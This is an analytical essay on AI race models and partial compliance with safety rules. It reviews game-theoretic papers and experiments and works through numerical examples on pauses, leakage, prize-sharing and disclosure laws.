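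*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about companies that are behind. Pairs of people raced each other, choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

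Players chose the unsafe option just as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. The rival's behavior mattered more. In the fullest statistical models, a player whose rival had just acted unsafely had more than 80% higher odds of doing the same. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, and their players were not executives answerable to lawyers and shareholders, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

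If violations spread this way, nine-in-ten compliance may not last. Suppose that, of ten developers, one always cheats, a second complies only if nobody cheats, a third tolerates one cheater, a fourth tolerates two, and so on. The first developer's cheating leads the second to cheat, then the third, until all ten are cheating. If the second developer tolerated one cheater, the chain would never start and compliance would stay at 90%. A compliance forecast based on the first month could therefore be far too high, and a small change, such as a promise to punish the first cheater quickly, could greatly increase compliance.

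### A race without a rule

Economists and AI researchers have built models of AI races to study such pressures. The best known is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It has no rule for teams to follow or break. Each of *n* teams has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

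A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

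*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Ten teams choose 0.1, and the chance is 90%.

Suppose a rule requires all ten teams to take complete precautions, and nine comply while the tenth chooses its own safety level. The tenth team's best choice is a level of about 0.55. It then wins about 55% of the time, and 45% of its wins end in disaster, so the overall risk is about 25%. Full compliance would cut the risk from 90% to zero, and 90% compliance achieves about 72% of that reduction. The violator is more careful than it would be without the rule, because its rivals' precautions slow them down and it can win without giving up all of its own.

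This is a reason to doubt that one developer's cheating always ruins a safety rule. But the calculation assumes that the other nine keep complying after they see the tenth pull ahead, and the experiment gives some reason to question that assumption.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk can rise when teams know each other's capability. With two teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, it rises from 50% to 67% if both teams have this knowledge, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. A disclosure law that revealed how close the race was could therefore do harm even if every developer obeyed it. Publishing safety failures without publishing capabilities might avoid this, though the two are hard to separate.

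### When a rule makes the racers worse off

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that teams copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance one step per round. Unsafe teams skip them and advance *s* steps, where *s* is now a speed, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

When the race is short and the prize is large, an all-unsafe race beats an all-safe one for the racers as long as *s* × (1 − risk of setback) is above 1. For *s* = 1.5, this divides races into three zones:

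| Risk of a setback | What teams do without a rule | What a safety rule would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Mostly act unsafely, and gain by it | Lower their welfare |
| 33 to 78% | Mostly act unsafely, and lose by it | Raise their welfare |
| Above 78% | Mostly act safely | Very little |

The middle zone grows as more teams join, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. In long races, the gains along the way matter more than the final prize. This can reverse the advice, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in some of these races.

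The model includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe team may be caught in any round and lose that round's earnings. This penalty matters a lot in a long race but hardly at all in a short one, where the lost earnings are tiny compared with the prize. A fine based on a developer's current revenue could fail in the same way if the developer believed that superintelligence was a year off.

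The model's "welfare" is the average payoff of the racers, so people outside the race don't count. That is still true in an extension where the setback also hurts the other racers, and the three zones for short races stay the same. A rule that costs developers money might be well worth it for everyone else, so the top row is a poor argument against regulating AI models that could kill bystanders.

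A later version, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), lets two teams agree to act safely and penalises only those that break the agreement. If a team refuses to pledge, it may take whatever risks it likes, but most of the careful teams then stop holding back too, so they aren't left as the only ones being careful. This produced more safety than punishment alone in the middle zone and avoided discouraging useful risks in the top zone. But the pledge does not restrain a developer that never signs, and that may be the developer the public most needs to restrain.

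### Races in which the danger is shared

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two players racing to deploy a powerful AI, where a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Tan argues that a greater danger may not slow the race at all.

Suppose deploying has a 50% chance of earning the winner 100 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 300. A player who deploys expects 50 − 150 = −100, and a player who waits while the rival deploys expects −150. Deploying is better by 50, even though its expected payoff is negative. If each player lost 3,000 in the catastrophe instead, the figures would be −1,450 and −1,500. Deploying would still be better by 50, because a player whose rival deploys faces the same expected loss from the catastrophe either way.

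This result assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead. Suppose instead that a rule stops the rival with probability *q*, and that nobody gains or loses anything if neither player deploys. A player who waits then loses 150 × (1 − *q*) on average, so waiting is better if *q* is above one-third. With the catastrophe at 3,000, *q* only has to be above about 3%. So the size of the danger does matter once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will obey. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first.

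Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and making the winner share the prize. Prize-sharing works even if some developers ignore safety rules, because it reduces what they gain by winning. But it requires the winner to hand over part of the prize, and Tan expects the winner to dominate everyone else.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader advances to a chosen point and then waits, while the follower races to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. The model has no government, so a firm that slows down does so because a disaster would end its own profits.

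The follower's racing adds no danger until it catches up with the leader, because only the leader's position matters. Cheating on a pause by a developer well behind the frontier may therefore be harmless for some time, which gives inspectors longer to find it.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The earlier finding that information is dangerous comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions once, so knowing about a close rival can only frighten them into taking fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, which makes cheating less rewarding. Real developers make decisions every week, so this newer model is the better guide for a disclosure law, unless the race is so close to its end that nobody has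 time to respond.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct model-based estimate of the effect of partial compliance. In its model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common limit, each lab puts half its computing power into making its models more capable, and the race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit set to maximise the labs' joint profits would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab kept to that limit, the other two would reduce the share of computing power they put into capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%.

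Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and in the model it achieves only 27% of the reduction. But a reduction proportional to compliance would be 33% when one lab in three complies, so the extra loss from partial compliance is modest. This is largely because the model gives each lab a third of the total hazard, which makes harm fall almost in proportion to compliance. The 75% and 18-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not a forecast.

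Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it. With ten labs, the prize would have to be more than 80 times that worth, and otherwise the other nine speed up slightly.

All of these models are highly simplified. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, and that markets and institutions could favour cooperation. If second place is worth a lot, developers have less reason to break a rule, and the models overstate how badly partial compliance will turn out.

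### When a partly obeyed rule is worse than none

The most common warning about partial compliance is that careful developers will fall behind. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

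An invented example shows when uneven compliance would make a rule harmful. A careful leader would finish in 24 months with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless follower would finish in 30 months with a 40% risk. The leader obeys a rule that delays it, and each month of delay lowers its risk by half a percentage point. The follower ignores the rule.

| Delay | Who finishes first | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
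| None | Leader, month 24 | 10% |
| 3 months | Leader, month 27 | 8.5% |
| 9 months | Follower, month 30 | 40% |
| 9 months, and chip controls delay the follower by 4 | Leader, month 33 | 5.5% |

The rule backfires only if the developers that obey would otherwise have finished first, the violators are more dangerous, and the delay is longer than the obeying developers' lead. If the follower were as careful as the leader, the nine-month delay would do little harm. If a careful follower obeyed the rule while a reckless leader ignored it, the rule would change little, because the leader would have finished first anyway.

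*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. One of Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead. Three in a row would take six to nine months, which could use up the whole lead if all other work stopped. The waits would set the leader back less than a full stop, since safety work and other research could continue, but a law that repeated them with every new model would need a way to shorten them if a foreign rival came close.

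### Work that moves elsewhere

Partial compliance can also backfire by moving dangerous work instead of stopping it. Economists call the same problem in climate policy carbon leakage. If one country taxes emissions, its steelworks may lose orders to foreign plants that don't pay the tax. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found that typical estimates of predicted leakage ranged from 5 to 25% and averaged 14%, so a country that cuts 100 tonnes would cause about 14 extra tonnes abroad. Naegele and Zaklan's 2019 study of actual trade in European manufacturing found no evidence of leakage under the EU's carbon market, though the EU had given many exposed firms free permits to prevent it.

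Leakage on this scale weakens a climate rule but doesn't defeat it, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a plant emits it. AI work, however, could become more dangerous when it moves. If 14% of the work a rule stopped reappeared elsewhere, the rule would be worse than no rule only if that work became more than about seven times as dangerous. At 25%, the threshold is four times. Such an increase seems unlikely for ordinary commercial products, but a secret military project might be that much more dangerous than the company it replaced.

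The percentages don't apply well to AI. Many countries can make steel, while few can supply advanced chips, so AI work should be harder to relocate. But chip smuggling and rented foreign data centres have already helped Chinese developers get around American controls.

Limits on research are a closer comparison. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. Furman, Murray and Stern estimated in 2012 that American output in the field then fell 35 to 40% below what they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came in the first two or three years, and the recovery came largely from elite universities and Americans working with foreign partners. An AI pause would be stricter than a funding rule, but private investors would also have far more to gain by getting round it.

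In *LessWrong* discussions, opponents of a pause expect a stronger effect. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, one opponent argues that many talented people stay out of frontier research because they can't catch up with the big laboratories, and would join in secretly if those laboratories stopped. Another participant replies that cheaper training methods already pay well, so a pause would not suddenly make them attractive. Neither has measurements to support their claim. Even if the opponent is right, newcomers would start with less computing power and no legal customers, so they would still be far behind.

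### False reassurance and pressure on others

The public could also come to believe that a partly obeyed rule has dealt with the problem. If a licence prevented 30 units of harm, but customers and legislators felt reassured and dropped other precautions that would have prevented 40, the public would be worse off. New York City's hiring law and the Biological Weapons Convention both gave misplaced reassurance. But neither case shows how much anyone relaxed as a result, which an analyst would need to know to estimate the effect of false reassurance.

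Developers may also become less cautious. In Gan's model, making safety research more productive leads the labs to race faster, which cancels 26 to 34% of the safety gained. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, cuts the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs raise their research from 50% to 75%. The offset is large, but the labs still end up safer in both cases.

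The better argument for partly obeyed rules is that they make violations slower and more expensive. Moonshot, for example, reportedly expects its major releases to slow if it loses its rented chips. A rule can have this effect on companies that never agreed to it if their suppliers obey it. A pause may therefore depend more on compliance by a few chipmakers and cloud companies than on compliance by the ninth or tenth developer.

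Compliance can also spread. Players in the race experiment were more likely to switch to the safe option after their rival had chosen it, and players in the dyke-like game were more likely to keep their promises if others had made similar ones. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that developers could set up a jointly owned insurer and use it to police one another. Each developer would have a financial reason to watch the others closely because it would have to help pay for their accidents.
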